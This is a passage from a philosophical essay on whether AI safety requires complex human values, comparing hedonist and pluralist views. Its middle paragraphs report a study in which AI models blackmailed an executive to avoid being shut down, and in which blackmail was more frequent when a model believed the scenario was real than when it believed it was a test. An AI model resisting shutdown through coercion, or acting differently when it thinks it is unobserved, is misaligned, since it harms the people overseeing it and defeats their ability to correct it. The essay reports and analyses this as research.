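The argument from familiar cases is weaker. Its conclusion was about an AI trained on a small but varied set of moral problems, whereas language models are trained on a very large part of what people have written about right and wrong. Something without a simple core can still be learned from enough examples, as English vocabulary is. Arbital advised being suspicious of an AI that seems to pull correct moral answers "from nowhere", since it might be saying what makes its programmers trust it. But a language model's answers draw on its training text, and its moral judgement extends to many situations that the text doesn't describe.

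A language model's conduct is less reliable than its judgement. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies by giving them control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. In one test, explicit instructions against such behaviour cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

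The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding the shutdown, so we can infer little about everyday use from the percentages. The models may also have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. But Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in only 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This counts against the idea that it was only acting, though what a model writes about its beliefs is weak evidence of them.

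This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring, at least in the modest sense that a model's moral judgement does not reliably control what it does. It gives much less support to the argument from familiar cases. The case was unusual, but some of the models judged it correctly and then acted against that judgement. They did not fail because value has too many parts for them to have learned, so a simple theory of value would not have helped them.

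A safe AI may need far less than a complete set of human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motives that matter most are the ones that make an AI refuse to go rogue, for example by deceiving people or seizing power. These motives apply to the AI's own actions rather than to the long-term future, and they need not resemble human motives. They only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI meets. On this view, an AI can be safe without knowing whether knowledge is good in itself. A hedonist and a pluralist could agree on this smaller target, although the blackmail experiment shows that companies had not reliably achieved it in 2025.

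### What a hedonist should still fear

The table sets out what each argument requires, with the two versions of the last argument in separate rows.

| Argument | Which of the three claims it needs | What else it needs | Can a hedonist reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not write a fixed goal by hand | None | Nobody can yet state exactly what we want, and the AI would follow the wording | No |
| A future steered by slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless | None | A standard of worth by which small errors are very costly | Not because he is a hedonist |
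| Good conduct in familiar cases will not extend to new ones | The normative claim, or a single good with a very long description | The AI has too few examples to learn the parts separately | Yes, if pleasure is simple enough to learn |
| Conduct that people approve of in familiar cases will not extend to new ones | The descriptive claim | The same | No, if he accepts the descriptive claim |

The hedonist's worst case is an AI that maximises something close to pleasure that isn't pleasure. He may find this harder to guard against than a pluralist would. A pluralist who sees a universe of tiny programs with high reward numbers has several grounds for objecting, since it contains no friendship, knowledge or beauty. The hedonist can object only that it contains no pleasure, and that judgement depends on the criterion for pleasure that the AI may have got wrong.

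A hedonist also has to fear that other people will succeed in building the AI they want. That AI might produce a future full of achievement, friendship and art, with everyone reasonably happy. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, if only conscious experience matters, that future could waste resources that might have supported beings in a state of bliss. Hedonists and pluralists give much the same advice about medicine and poverty, but their ideal futures have little in common. The hedonist can expect most people to resist his ideal as strongly as they would resist a future filled with paperclips.

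The hedonist might do better by bargaining with pluralists than by competing with them. Suppose that value, for him, grows in proportion to the resources he controls, while pluralists get nearly everything they want from a tenth of the reachable galaxies, because further copies of a good civilisation add little by their standard. If the pluralists kept a tenth and gave him the rest, he would get 90% of his best future and they would lose almost nothing they value, unless they thought his use of the galaxies was actively bad. Forethought considers such trade the most likely route to a mostly great future. The trade requires that the people making it still control what their machines do.
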